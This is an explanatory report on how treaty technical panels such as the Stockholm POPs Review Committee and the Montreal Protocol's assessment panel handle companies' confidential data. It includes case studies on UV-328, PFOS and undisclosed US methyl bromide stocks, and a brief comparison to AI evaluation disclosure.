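# Confidential Business Information Supplied to Treaty Technical Panels

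## Treaty technical panels and companies' confidential information

Treaties on chemicals, weapons and pollution often have to cover products that did not exist when states signed them. Drafters therefore put the parts that may need to change, such as a list of banned substances or a numerical threshold, in an annex and set up a technical panel to advise on amending it. A technical panel is a body of experts that assesses scientific or technical evidence for the parties to a treaty or the members of an international organisation. A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union (EU), that the treaty binds.

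The companies that a change would affect hold much of the evidence such a panel needs. A manufacturer has often paid for the safety studies on its product, and it knows how much of the product it makes, who buys it and what could replace it. Companies tend to share this evidence only as confidential business information, which is information that a company gives to an authority or panel on condition that it is not passed on, because disclosure could harm the company's commercial position. The submitter is whoever supplies the information, whether a company, a state or an observer at the treaty's meetings. The submitter can mark a passage as confidential, which is called designation, and rules then restrict who may read it.

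Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, including anything dangerous, or how it behaves. Training details describe how a developer made the model, including its data, computing power, architecture and methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, adds that developers often keep proprietary control over key information. Most of the practical experience with handling company secrets comes from chemicals and weapons treaties, which have done so for decades.

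### How a panel's advice becomes a treaty change

The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) bans or restricts chemicals that resist breaking down, build up in living things and travel far from their source. Its text sets out how expert advice becomes a binding rule. First, a party to the treaty proposes a chemical. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee. The committee's members are experts in chemical assessment or management. Governments designate them, and the conference of the parties (the meeting of all states bound by the treaty) appoints them.

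The committee first applies screening criteria. If the chemical meets them, the committee invites all parties and observers to send information and writes a risk profile. It then decides whether the chemical is likely, because of its long-range transport, to do enough harm to people or the environment to warrant global action. The committee can decide that it is without full scientific certainty. If it does, it asks for information on social and economic considerations and compares possible control measures. Finally, it recommends whether to list the chemical, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting.

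The conference takes the decision. It amends the annex by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting. One year after the United Nations formally communicates the amendment, it binds every party that has not given notice that it cannot accept it. (A party may also declare, when it joins, that such amendments bind it only if it ratifies them.)

Companies have no vote in this procedure and no duties under it. The convention binds its parties, and the committee can only invite information, so a company that withholds it does not breach the treaty.

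The conference can also depart from the committee's advice. When it listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos in 2025, the number of exempted uses grew from seven to 22 during negotiations, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April – 9 May 2025* records that some delegates objected that the committee had already reviewed exemptions and that late requests bypassed scientific scrutiny, while many others pointed to food security and a lack of proven alternatives. The report also covers the Rotterdam Convention, the sister treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, whose parties agree that chrysotile asbestos meets every criterion for listing but still have not reached the consensus they need to list it.

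The same 2025 meetings also dealt with a case in which evidence from industry was missing. In 2023 the Stockholm parties had listed UV-328, an ultraviolet filter for plastics. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 1 May 2025*, a co-chair of the talks recalled that the review committee had received assurances that aircraft makers would be using alternatives before the ban took effect. Parties said they had only recently learned of problems with those alternatives. Many countries were waiting for aircraft that contained the chemical, and delivery could have put them in breach. On 25 February 2025, one day before the listing entered into force, Ethiopia gave notice that it could not accept the listing (*Ethiopia: Notification under Article 22 (3) (b)*, circulated by the United Nations, 2025). Several other parties also opted out.

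Ethiopia then proposed an exemption, and for the first time the conference reopened a listing. The United Nations' *Amendment to Annex A on the listing of UV-328* (2025) allows the chemical in certain tapes, adhesives and coatings on aircraft until the end of 2030 at the latest. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many parties worried about the precedent. They feared that amending a settled listing because of new information from industry would give companies less reason to engage before a decision, and might even encourage anti-competitive practices. IPEN (2025), a network of environmental groups, had argued that parties and observers had ample time to submit information and that the aerospace industry was heavily involved. None of these accounts shows that a company hid anything, and the quantities involved were very small. But the committee's view of the alternatives was based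 at least partly on an assurance that proved wrong, and the parties found out after they had voted.

### Know-how, exclusive use and security

People use the word "confidential" for several interests that call for different treatment. Three of them matter for technical panels.

The most familiar concern is the secrecy of know-how, since a company does not want rivals to learn how it makes its product. Such know-how is usually a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Disclosure does lasting damage because a competitor cannot unlearn a manufacturing method. According to *Pesticides* (Nemajovsky 1989), US pesticide law let the Environmental Protection Agency publish safety studies but not manufacturing methods, quality control methods or the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients.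 The agency could disclose even these if doing so was necessary to protect health or the environment.

A company may also want to stop rivals from profiting from its test data, whether or not anyone can read them. To get a product approved, it submits a dossier of studies and summaries for the regulator to assess. The studies can cost millions of dollars, and a competitor that could rely on them freely would enter the market without paying. Legislators therefore grant exclusive use, a period in which competitors may not rely on a company's test data to get their own products approved. Under the US rules that Nemajovsky set out, this period was ten years from registration, followed by five years in which a competitor could rely on the data if it paid. The same 1978 statute opened safety studies to the public, but the right to read a study did not include the right to rely on it. In one 1983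 arbitration, compensation came to about $15.5 million, by one commentator's estimate, because the arbitrators counted the value of entering the market sooner. A share of the testing costs alone would have been about $1.5 million.

Security is a separate interest from a company's commercial one. Some information could help someone cause harm, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent or the full record of an AI evaluation showing which questions drew useful answers about pathogens. The danger is to the public, so it remains even if the company is willing to publish, has been paid for the information, or has reached the end of its exclusive-use period. Governments also claim this interest in their own right, sometimes against other governments.

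A single file can contain all of these. The usual answer is redaction, which means removing confidential passages before a document is shared or published. It works only if the person redacting knows which interest each passage involves. For example, a toxicity study that deserves ten years' protection from free-riding may not need to be secret.

### What Article 39 of TRIPS protects

The general international rule on company secrets is Article 39 of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

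Paragraph 2 deals with know-how. Members must enable people and companies to prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using their information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information has to pass three tests:

- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally handle that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
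- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples of dishonest practice. A rival that develops the same formula through its own research does nothing wrong under this paragraph.

The Stockholm Convention's *Draft code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2008), written for the review committee, defines confidential information as information that the submitter has designated as such in line with the code's principles and that is not already public. The definition does not require commercial value, so a panel can end up protecting material that would not qualify as a trade secret in court.

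Paragraph 3 covers undisclosed test or other data that a government requires before it will approve the marketing of a drug or farm chemical that uses a new chemical entity. It applies only if producing the data took considerable effort. The government must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also protect them against disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to ensure that the data remain protected against unfair commercial use. A government can therefore publish a rat study on a new herbicide if it stops competitors from exploiting the study unfairly. The paragraph does not define unfair commercial use or set how many years the protection must last.

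Under the Stockholm Convention, one of the chemicals treaties, parties may not treat information on the health and safety of humans and the environment as confidential. The exceptions in paragraph 3 leave room to meet both this obligation and the obligation to protect confidential information, although the two appear to conflict.

Under Article 73(a), a WTO member does not have to provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The wording leaves that judgement to the member, whereas a company's claim to a trade secret has to meet stated tests.

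TRIPS leaves two large gaps for technical panels. Paragraph 3 covers drugs and farm chemicals, so test data on an industrial chemical such as UV-328, or on an AI model, must qualify as secrets under paragraph 2 to be protected. TRIPS also binds only WTO members, and a treaty secretariat is not one, so a company sending a file to an international panel depends mostly on the panel's own rules.

### Three ways secrecy can distort a decision

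An information asymmetry exists when one side to a decision knows relevant facts that another side does not. Company secrets can create one at three points in a treaty process.

Members of the Stockholm committee may read confidential information once they have signed a declaration of non-disclosure, but under the draft code the committee's decisions, recommendations and reports may not contain any of it. The experts also cannot tell the governments that designated them what they read. The parties therefore have to vote on a conclusion while taking some of the evidence for it on trust.

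*Some parties have seen evidence that others have not.* A company that sells a pesticide in a country with a strong regulator will have filed a dossier there, and that government knows its contents when it negotiates. Other governments have no comparable file. Some parties have no scheme for assessing pesticides and industrial chemicals, and the preamble of the Stockholm Convention encourages them to set one up. Governments can also have unequal knowledge of quantities, as with the undisclosed stocks of the fumigant methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

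*Only the company knows that the evidence exists.* No one has designated the evidence as confidential, so the panel sees no redactions that might prompt it to ask questions. Companies in this position often disclose selectively, supplying favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. Pesticide makers, for example, did not pass some toxicity studies on to European regulators. Better access rules don't solve this problem, because they apply only to documents that someone has handed over. Solving it requires a duty to disclose and some means of discovering breaches.

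The three can conflict. A promise of strict secrecy may persuade a company to give a panel a previously unknown study, but the parties would not see it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that is a good exchange.

### The arguments for and against confidentiality

Defenders of confidentiality start from the fact that a panel cannot compel companies to submit data. Nemajovsky, arguing from the industry's standpoint, wrote that international pesticide regulation depends largely on the willingness of individual firms to submit proprietary data. For many years manufacturers were very reluctant to give data to any international body. They feared that a competitor would use the data to register the same product abroad, or that a foreign government would use the data to blacklist the compound or the company. A 1983 agreement on data security did much to reassure them. Defenders therefore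 expect that a panel offering no protection will receive fewer studies and give worse advice, and that firms that cooperate will end up subsidising those that do not.

Companies were probably reluctant to supply data, but as of 1989 there was no known case of company data leaking from the pesticide panel through a security lapse. Their two fears also call for different responses. If companies fear that competitors will benefit from their expensive tests for free, a waiting period or a payment can protect their exclusive use of the data without keeping it secret. If they fear that a government will ban a product after reading its safety data, the government's motive matters. It may be political, as Western firms suspected of the Eastern Bloc, but the government may equally be using the data as intended, to judge whether the product is safe.

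A company also takes a risk by not participating. Nemajovsky warned manufacturers that the panel might review a pesticide anyway, using published research or a rival's submission, and reach a result less favorable to them. The threat to withhold data is therefore most effective when nobody else could have produced the data.

The case against confidentiality is that outsiders cannot check a claim without seeing the evidence for it. The pesticide panel itself gave published data more weight than unpublished data, other things being equal, because editors and referees had examined the published data and other scientists had had the chance to object. For unpublished work, it asked for the name of the expert who supervised the tests and for procedures detailed enough to let it recreate the conditions. This information substitutes for open scrutiny, but only the panel can use it. The Stockholm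 Convention's draft code begins by acknowledging that designating information as confidential could limit the committee's ability to carry out its mandate, which calls for open and transparent work. Submitters should therefore try to keep what they send non-confidential.

Disputes over confidential data are often about how much detail is released. In 1982 the US pesticide industry backed a bill that would have let the public see safety data only in a reading room, and only as summaries. Congress did not act on it. Two years later industry groups accepted that people could obtain the studies, but wanted them to publish no more than brief excerpts or summaries. Public interest groups wanted the right to publish whatever was needed for a meaningful evaluation of the pesticide. The difference matters because a summary gives its writer's conclusions, and other scientists need the raw data, the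 individual measurements or outputs behind the study, to test them.

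## The Stockholm Convention: a confidentiality code for a chemicals review committee

The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee has 31 government-nominated members from the five United Nations regional groups. They meet about once a year, usually with far more observers than members present. By October 2025 the conference of the parties had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). Parties often add exemptions of their own, but a company that opposes a listing has to make its case before the committee reports, probably with its rivals and critics in the room.

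The committee relies more on companies for information as a review goes on. Screening concerns the chemical's properties, for which Annex D of the Stockholm Convention (2019) sets thresholds, such as a half-life in water of more than two months and a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. University and government laboratories can measure these properties. For the risk profile, under Annex E, the committee also wants to know how much of the chemical companies make, where, and for what uses. In the last stage, under Annex F, it needs to know what control measures and substitutes cost and how well they work. Often only the manufacturers and their customers have this information.

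### What a submitter may keep secret

Under Article 9(5) of the Stockholm Convention, health and safety information cannot be confidential. Parties that exchange other information must protect any confidential information as they mutually agree. The article does not define health and safety information, but the committee's code of practice lists items in Annexes E and F that no submitter may designate as confidential. Items in those annexes that are not on the list remain open to designation.

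| Stage | A submitter may designate | Never confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile (Annex E) | Production quantities and locations; uses | Releases; hazard assessment; behaviour in the environment; monitoring data; exposure; official risk evaluations; status under other treaties |
| Control measures (Annex F) | Feasibility and cost of controls; feasibility, cost, efficacy, availability and accessibility of alternatives; economic and social costs; waste disposal | Risks of alternatives; effects on health, farming and wildlife; public access to information; monitoring capacity; control actions that governments have taken |

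Roughly, information about a chemical's effects is public and information about the business of making it can be secret, but the two are hard to separate. If plants of a certain type lose about 0.1% of their output and a country reports releases of two tonnes, anyone can work out that it produced about 2,000 tonnes. The committee has a bigger problem when nobody has measured releases. An assessor then has to estimate them from production and use figures, and if those are secret, outsiders cannot check the estimate.

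Some items could be treated as either confidential or public. Annex F asks for the costs of control measures, "including environmental and health costs", and the code lets submitters designate these as confidential. But a health cost is arguably health information, and the convention takes precedence over the code, so a company would have a weak case for withholding it. A submitter may also designate the price of an alternative as confidential, but information on alternatives is public when it is part of a government's account of its own control actions.

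The code also prohibits anyone from designating information as confidential, whatever its subject, if it is already public or if the law of its country of origin does not allow it to be confidential. Because national laws differ, the committee might have to protect one country's production figure but not another's.

When the parties considered the code in 2007, India objected that production data should not be confidential at all, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP3)* (2007). The chair promised to note India's concern in the meeting report, and the conference adopted the code. The convention offers some support for India's position. A party may let a company keep using certain listed chemicals inside a closed system, as an ingredient for making something else, but the party must notify the secretariat of total production and use,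 or give a reasonable estimate. The secretariat must make that notification public.

### The Rotterdam and Minamata clauses

Article 17 of the Minamata Convention on Mercury (2013) repeats the Stockholm rule almost word for word. Article 14 of the Rotterdam Convention (1998), which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, lists the information that parties may not treat as confidential instead of setting a general rule on health and safety. The list includes safety data sheets, expiry dates, advice on precautions, the contents of certain government notifications and the summary results of toxicity tests. Parties protect other confidential information as they mutually agree.

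A list is easier to apply, since an official can check whether a document is on it. But because Article 14 uses the word "summary", a party can insist that test results are public only in summary form, and the raw data may stay secret. Access to raw data can matter a great deal, as it did when independent scientists reanalysed the data behind a study of the pesticide chlorpyrifos. The Stockholm and Minamata wording is broad enough to cover a whole study, including its raw data, but neither treaty settles whether it does.

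Of the two older treaties, the Rotterdam Convention is more open about production figures. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical notifies the secretariat and includes any available estimates of the quantities produced, imported, exported and used. Article 14 makes those estimates non-confidential. The same tonnage could therefore be public under the Rotterdam Convention but confidential when submitted to the Stockholm committee.

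### How the code works

The committee started with provisional arrangements in 2005 (reproduced on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties). A submitter could label specific items as confidential, but the protection applied only if the secretariat or the committee agreed. In November 2006 the committee sent a full draft code of practice to the conference (Stockholm Convention, *Confidentiality arrangements*, 2006). The conference adopted the code in May 2007, in a decision also available on InforMEA.

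The code has been in force since 2007, but its status has been confusing because the secretariat printed it in April 2008 as a "draft code of practice", citing the same decision, SC-3/9. The word "draft" is probably left over from the committee's version. It does not appear in the title of the Stockholm Convention's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2010) or in the secretariat's own list, the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Publications*. The code is a decision of the conference and not part of the treaty, so the conference can change it without ratification by states.

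A submitter that wants protection must separate the confidential passages from the rest of its information, label them, and document the basis for its claim. Observers can do this as well as parties, so a trade association does not need a government to act for it. The submitter and either the secretariat or the committee's chair must then agree on whether the label is necessary and how members will see the material. If they cannot agree, the submitter may withdraw the material.

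The code gives the chair little guidance in that discussion. It excludes certain items but does not require commercial value or set any other test of what deserves protection.

Once there is agreement, the submitter must also write a non-confidential version of the document as far as practicable, for example by replacing an exact tonnage with a range. The parties outside the committee will see only this version, and the submitter decides how to word it.

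The security rules are simple enough for a small office that keeps paper files. Submitters normally deliver the material on paper, with every page marked as confidential. The secretariat locks it away, logs each time someone takes it out, and may not enter it in an electronic database unless the submitter agrees. Only staff who need the material may see it. All confidential material gets the same protection, whereas the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts its files into several levels of secrecy.

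Committee members who have signed the non-disclosure declaration read the material together in a closed session, or individually under supervision at the secretariat's offices. The submitter can also allow the secretariat to send them copies. The committee's reports may use conclusions drawn from the material without reproducing it. At the end of the review, the secretariat returns the papers to the submitter or destroys them.

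Members raised doubts about this arrangement in debate. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-2)* (2006), the chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, warned that confidential information would be hard to use as a convincing argument. Mauritius suggested sanctions for leaks. The code has no sanctions of its own and relies on the declaration, members' national laws and the United Nations' staff rules.

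Sierra Leone asked what would happen if members chose not to receive confidential information, as the code allows. Arndt replied that the committee could not act on the information without a quorum. Members might well decline it because many of them also advise their own governments, and anyone who had read a confidential production figure would have to give that advice as if they had not seen it.

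### The submitter's advantages

Without the right to withdraw, few companies would show a sensitive document to an international office that could refuse to protect it and then publish it. But the right applies to any information on which the two sides fail to agree, apparently including information that can never be confidential. If a manufacturer asks for protection for an unpublished toxicity study, for example, the chair must refuse, because Article 9(5) does not allow health studies to be kept confidential. The manufacturer can then withdraw the study, and Article 9(5) does not oblige it to provide the study.

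The code also does not require anyone to record a withdrawal. The chair or a staff member may know that a study exists, and even roughly what it found, while the other members and the parties do not know it exists. A short public note that a submitter had withdrawn a study on a named subject would reveal no trade secret, and it would let parties ask the company for the study or commission their own.

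Barring outside experts from confidential papers reduces the risk of leaks, but it also deprives the committee of help where it needs it most. Its members are mostly specialists in chemicals, while the information that submitters may designate as confidential is largely commercial. At a 2006 meeting, Arndt noted that the committee needed more socio-economic experts, especially from developing countries. The same meeting approved a roster of outside experts to assist the committee, but the code bars them from reading confidential cost data.

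The gap showed in 2014, when the committee reviewed pentachlorophenol, a preservative for wooden utility poles. The Canadian member said the social and economic questions were beyond her expertise as a specialist in these pollutants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Meeting of the Stockholm Convention's Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-10)* (2014). At the same meeting, an invited scientist from Duke University could present her evidence on how a flame retardant breaks down because it was not confidential, and the views of outside experts seemed to carry weight with members.

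The submitter, by contrast, may attend the closed session if the committee invites it. The people who compiled the figures can explain them and correct misunderstandings, but nobody with an opposing interest can be there. In the open discussion of pentachlorophenol, makers of galvanised steel argued that steel poles were available and would save 10–20% over their lifetime, while the wood-preserving industry insisted that it had no better alternative. Both had a commercial interest, and members could weigh their claims against each other. If the wood preservers had presented their costs in a closed session, the steel makers could not have challenged them. The committee could reduce the imbalance by hearing the submitter's explanation and then asking it to leave before members discuss the figures, which the code does not prevent.

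Returning the papers at the end of a review causes problems later, because the committee often returns to a chemical years after its listing to assess whether the remaining uses are still necessary. By then many members will have been replaced (17 of the 31 were new in 2014), and the secretariat may no longer have the data behind the original recommendation.

### Missing data on PFOS

There is little evidence that submitters have used the code much. In May 2007, just before the code was adopted, Arndt told the conference that the committee had dealt with eight chemicals without any confidentiality problems, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *POPS COP-3 Highlights* (2007). The International Trade Union Confederation raised concerns about the confidentiality of health and environmental information. Later disputes were mostly about data that never reached the committee.

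The clearest case is perfluorooctane sulfonic acid (PFOS), whose uses include fire-fighting foam, metal plating and ant bait. The parties restricted it in 2009 but still allowed 20 uses. They later asked the committee to evaluate the alternatives so they could decide in 2015 which of those uses to continue.

A working group screened the alternatives for persistence and build-up in living things, and then for the other properties of a persistent organic pollutant. In a draft that the committee discussed in 2014, the group concluded that alternatives existed for most of the permitted uses, and classed 18 substances as unlikely to be persistent organic pollutants. Chlorpyrifos appeared to meet all the criteria, though the data were uncertain, and the parties listed it in 2025.

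The group had too little information on many other substances. Its co-chair, Martien Janssen of the Netherlands, blamed the confidentiality of information on industrial chemicals, which he called the "main challenge" of the assessment. The committee had done better with the pesticide endosulfan because the properties of its alternatives were public. When Kuwait asked how to solve the problem, the environmental network IPEN answered that governments control their own confidentiality rules.

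Production was unclear as well. Some countries reported that they still used PFOS, but the committee could not tell whether they were making it, importing it or using up old stocks. These call for different measures, since a production ban does not affect existing stocks. Missing data can also favour those who want to keep using a chemical. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin expected that parties might keep the existing exemptions, because changing them without the facts could harm their own industries.

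The code would have been of limited help. It covers information submitted under Article 8, the procedure for listing new chemicals, but the PFOS work was a review of exemptions for a chemical already listed. Even if the committee had applied the code, a manufacturer could have requested confidentiality for price or production volume but not for its substitute's toxicity, because the risks of alternatives are on the list of information that may never be confidential. It is unclear whether manufacturers could have kept the composition of their products confidential, because chemical identity appears in Annex D, which that list does not mention.

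The committee was still collecting production data on PFOS in 2025, when only a few permitted uses were due to continue. An observer from China confirmed that the country was not producing the chemical as of December 2023. The International Panel on Chemical Pollution, a scientists' network, had found that Brazil imported none from China in 2023 or 2024. Trade figures like these let a panel check a statement about production without seeing company records. They could not show whether another country was still producing PFOS, and Janssen wanted to keep asking about this.

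Companies sometimes publish such figures themselves. At the same meeting, a pharmaceutical association defended an exemption for a chemical used in making inhalers. It reported that production used about 15 tonnes of a related compound a year and released less than six grams of the restricted chemical. The industry needed the exemption, so it had good reason to disclose the figures. But the association knew of only two companies that used the compound, and a committee member suspected there might be other producers and uses.

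Secrecy explains only some of the gaps in information that members complained of in 2025. Timo Seppälä of Finland noted that some sectors, such as defence, had not been forthcoming with information. Carmakers had trouble getting answers from their own suppliers, and an Irish observer said the semiconductor industry had learned late, from a supplier, that it was using two chemicals under review. Companies that lack data cannot supply it, even under a promise of confidentiality. Several members and observers wanted to involve industry earlier, during screening or the risk profile, so that it would have time to question its suppliers. The committee set up a working group on better ways to collect information, which was to report to its twenty-second meeting (POPRC.22), scheduled for September 2026 in Rome.

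## The Montreal Protocol: the undisclosed methyl bromide stocks

The Stockholm committee lacked production data on PFOS partly because nobody had supplied them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a government knew how much methyl bromide American companies had in storage but kept the figure confidential for at least two years, although the other parties needed it.

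Methyl bromide is a toxic gas. Growers inject it into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes or peppers, and millers use it to kill insects. At least half of what goes into the soil escapes into the air and damages the ozone layer. The parties brought the gas under the protocol in 1992. They later agreed that industrialised countries would stop making and importing it on 1 January 2005, ten years before developing countries.

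### The critical-use exemption

The ban covered production and imports but not use, so companies could keep selling gas made before 2005. New production required an exemption for "critical" uses, under conditions the parties had set in a 1997 decision. A government had to determine that growers had no feasible alternative and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market. Even then, the parties would permit new production only if methyl bromide was "not available in sufficient quantity and quality from existing stocks", bearing in mind the needs of developing countries. Users also had to limit emissions, and the country had to have a research programme on alternatives.

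Growers apply to their government, which sends a nomination to the treaty's secretariat. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee assesses the nomination and reports to its parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The parties then set two limits for each country, one on total critical use and a lower one on new production.

The parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004). The remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks that the United States "has recognized to be available". The parties therefore knew that American stocks existed, but they let the US government judge how much was available.

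### What the panel examined

The parties had asked the panel to check nominations against the stock condition. TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004) quotes the condition and makes the committee responsible for applying it. But the panel's stated reasons for reducing requests concerned farming practice. It cut doses to a standard 350 or 450 kilograms per hectare, assuming growers would cover the soil with less permeable film. Where growers could begin switching to an alternative, it typically cut another 10–20%. For 2006 it recommended about 6,898 of the 9,379 tonnes the United States requested, including a small later correction by TEAP.

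The panel also defined its "not recommended" category as a finding that feasible alternatives existed, so a request could hardly fail because the country already had enough methyl bromide in stock.

In June 2004 the panel had classed 34 of 115 nominations as "unable to assess", including 64% of the tonnage requested for 2006. It sent questions to the 12 governments concerned, and all of them replied. The panel could have treated a missing stock figure the same way, but in its report it asked for more data only on nursery plants and orchard replanting.

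The parties asked for more information than the panel did. In late 2004 they adopted an accounting form for critical uses, which TEAP included in its *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005). The handbook also repeated the parties' view that the nominating government must supply enough information for the committee to judge whether a request meets every condition. The United States filed its first form in May 2006. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007), the United States had revised the form slightly because it was treating the size of the pre-2005 inventory as confidential. The original form presumably required that figure.

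### Two years of requests

In August 2004 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued to obtain the national total. NRDC (2004) said that EPA had collected stock data but refused to release them because the companies claimed confidentiality. The group concluded from an EPA letter to Congress and another EPA document that the companies held at least 22 million pounds (about 10,000 tonnes).

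Three weeks later EPA ordered all holders of methyl bromide stocks, which it estimated to number 54, to report how much they had. An officer of each company had to certify the answer under penalty of law. A company could claim confidentiality by marking its response. EPA wanted the data to work out how much stock was available and how much new production to allow, which was the judgement the treaty required. It also gave a consulting firm, ICF, access to the confidential answers to help with the analysis, but the treaty's other parties had no access to them.

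In March 2006 a federal district court upheld EPA's decision to keep each company's stock confidential. EPA published the national total that September, after chemical companies dropped the lawsuits they had filed to keep the data private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*. Drusilla Hufford, who ran EPA's ozone division, said the agency was glad that it could now legally disclose the information. By 2007 EPA considered the total "clearly not entitled to confidential treatment", which makes it hard to see why the same kind of total had been confidential in 2004.

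NRDC had also challenged the exemption itself in a separate case, but an appeals court denied its petition on 29 August 2006 (ELR, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, 2006). Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), the producers' law firm, explained that the decisions in question do not have the force of law in the United States. One of those decisions contained the stock condition. If American courts would not enforce that condition, only the other parties to the Protocol could, and they did not have the total for the stocks.

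### Was the stock sufficient?

EPA's *Methyl Bromide* lists the pre-2005 inventory year by year. Companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004 and 9,974 tonnes a year later. The United States had permission for 8,942 tonnes of critical use in 2005, and EPA (2005) authorised another 611 tonnes from stocks. The total, 9,553 tonnes, was about 3,400 tonnes less than the inventory at the start of the year.

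Total use was higher, because growers without an exemption could still buy old stock. The inventory fell by 3,020 tonnes during 2005. If companies also made and sold the full 7,659 tonnes of new gas, Americans used about 10,680 tonnes. This fits the Los Angeles Times figure of more than 23 million pounds, of which about 2.5 million went to growers outside the critical list. The old stock could have covered the year's total use, with about 2,300 tonnes left over.

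It could not have covered 2006 as well. EPA and the industry defended the stock as a reserve. Hufford said that growers needed a "cushion" in case production stopped, and that the inventory was shrinking by about 20% a year. David McAllister of Chemtura, the only American producer, said a reserve of at least a year's supply was critical in case of a catastrophic interruption or an unexpected pest. David Riggs, speaking for a coalition of 35 farm associations, thought the right size was debatable but stressed that the stock was falling. NRDC's David Doniger replied that countries were supposed to hold as little as possible, a couple of months' worth.

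The amount of new gas the country needed in 2005 depends almost entirely on which of these reserves one accepts. The table assumes total use of 10,680 tonnes and measures the reserve against the 9,553 tonnes of authorised critical use.

| Reserve left at the end of 2005 | New production needed in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Two months (about 1,600 tonnes) | None |
| Six months (about 4,800 tonnes) | About 2,500 tonnes |
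| One year (about 9,550 tonnes) | About 7,200 tonnes |

The 7,659 tonnes that the parties permitted come closest to a one-year reserve, but as EPA acknowledged, the parties had taken no decision on a reserve of methyl bromide. The growers did have a precedent, because the parties had let makers of asthma inhalers hold up to a year's supply of another ozone-depleting gas.

EPA later estimated that a smaller reserve was needed than the industry had claimed. It calculated that imports would take up to 15 weeks to replace lost American production. Because demand peaks early in the year, covering those weeks would take about half a year's supply for critical uses. Several commenters asked for a full year's supply, but EPA refused. By EPA's six-month standard, about two-thirds of the new production permitted for 2005 was unnecessary.

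A particular grower may also be able to buy less methyl bromide than the national total suggests. One growers' association told EPA that uneven distribution had left some farms unable to get or afford the gas in the autumns of 2005 and 2006. The parties might have accepted that argument, or the case for a large reserve, but they could not assess either properly without knowing how much gas was in stock.

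### Allocations after the release

The parties met in New Delhi a few weeks after the release to set limits for 2008. NRDC's *Chemical Companies Rake in Millions Producing Unnecessary Ozone-Depleting Chemical* (2006) describes how NRDC gave delegates the stock figures and urged them to block new production. The parties still allowed the United States 5,356 tonnes for critical uses, of which up to 4,595 tonnes could be newly produced.

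In December 2005, before they knew the total size of the stocks, the parties approved about 6,750 tonnes of critical use for 2007, of which about 1,660 tonnes was to come from stocks (Morrissey 2006, *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). For 2008, after they had learned the total, they required only 761 tonnes from stocks. The share of critical use to come from stocks fell from about 25% to 14%.

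They did cut the American request more deeply for 2008, approving about 84% of it compared with 91% for 2007. But better alternatives to methyl bromide could explain that cut, since the panel had been reducing requests on those grounds for years.

In September 2007 the parties changed the wording of the limits, allowing the United States 3,962 tonnes of new production for 2009 "minus available stocks". This tied production directly to the inventory for the first time, although the United States still calculated how much was available.

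EPA also held production below what the parties allowed. For 2008 it permitted 3,084 tonnes of new methyl bromide, a third less than the ceiling, and let companies sell 1,730 tonnes of old stock to critical users. The release of the stock figures was probably not the main reason, because a rule EPA issued in February 2006, seven months earlier, had already made critical users draw more from stocks than the parties required.

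The parties therefore set American production limits for 2006 and 2007 without an official figure for existing stocks, even though they had made new production conditional on those stocks. The case of 2005 is less clear, because the parties decided in March 2004 and EPA did not order its full count until August. It is doubtful that earlier disclosure would have changed the result. NRDC's minimum figure of 22 million pounds, public since August 2004, was already more than a year's critical use. Delegates could have demanded the exact number then, and when they did have it, they asked for less to come from stocks. Earlier disclosure would still have given critics of the exemptions a stronger case, especially in Europe, where users had to draw on existing stocks first.

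### The panel's rules on confidential information

UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* reproduces the panel's current terms, which date from 2012. They close the panel's meetings to observers, though anyone may present information with prior notice. Only members and people designated by the panel or its committees may see drafts and the material under review. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies.

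The code of conduct bars members from knowingly taking advantage of information they obtain through their work that is not generally available. Members may decline to disclose an interest if disclosure would harm the confidentiality of commercial, government or industrial information. They must then declare that they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

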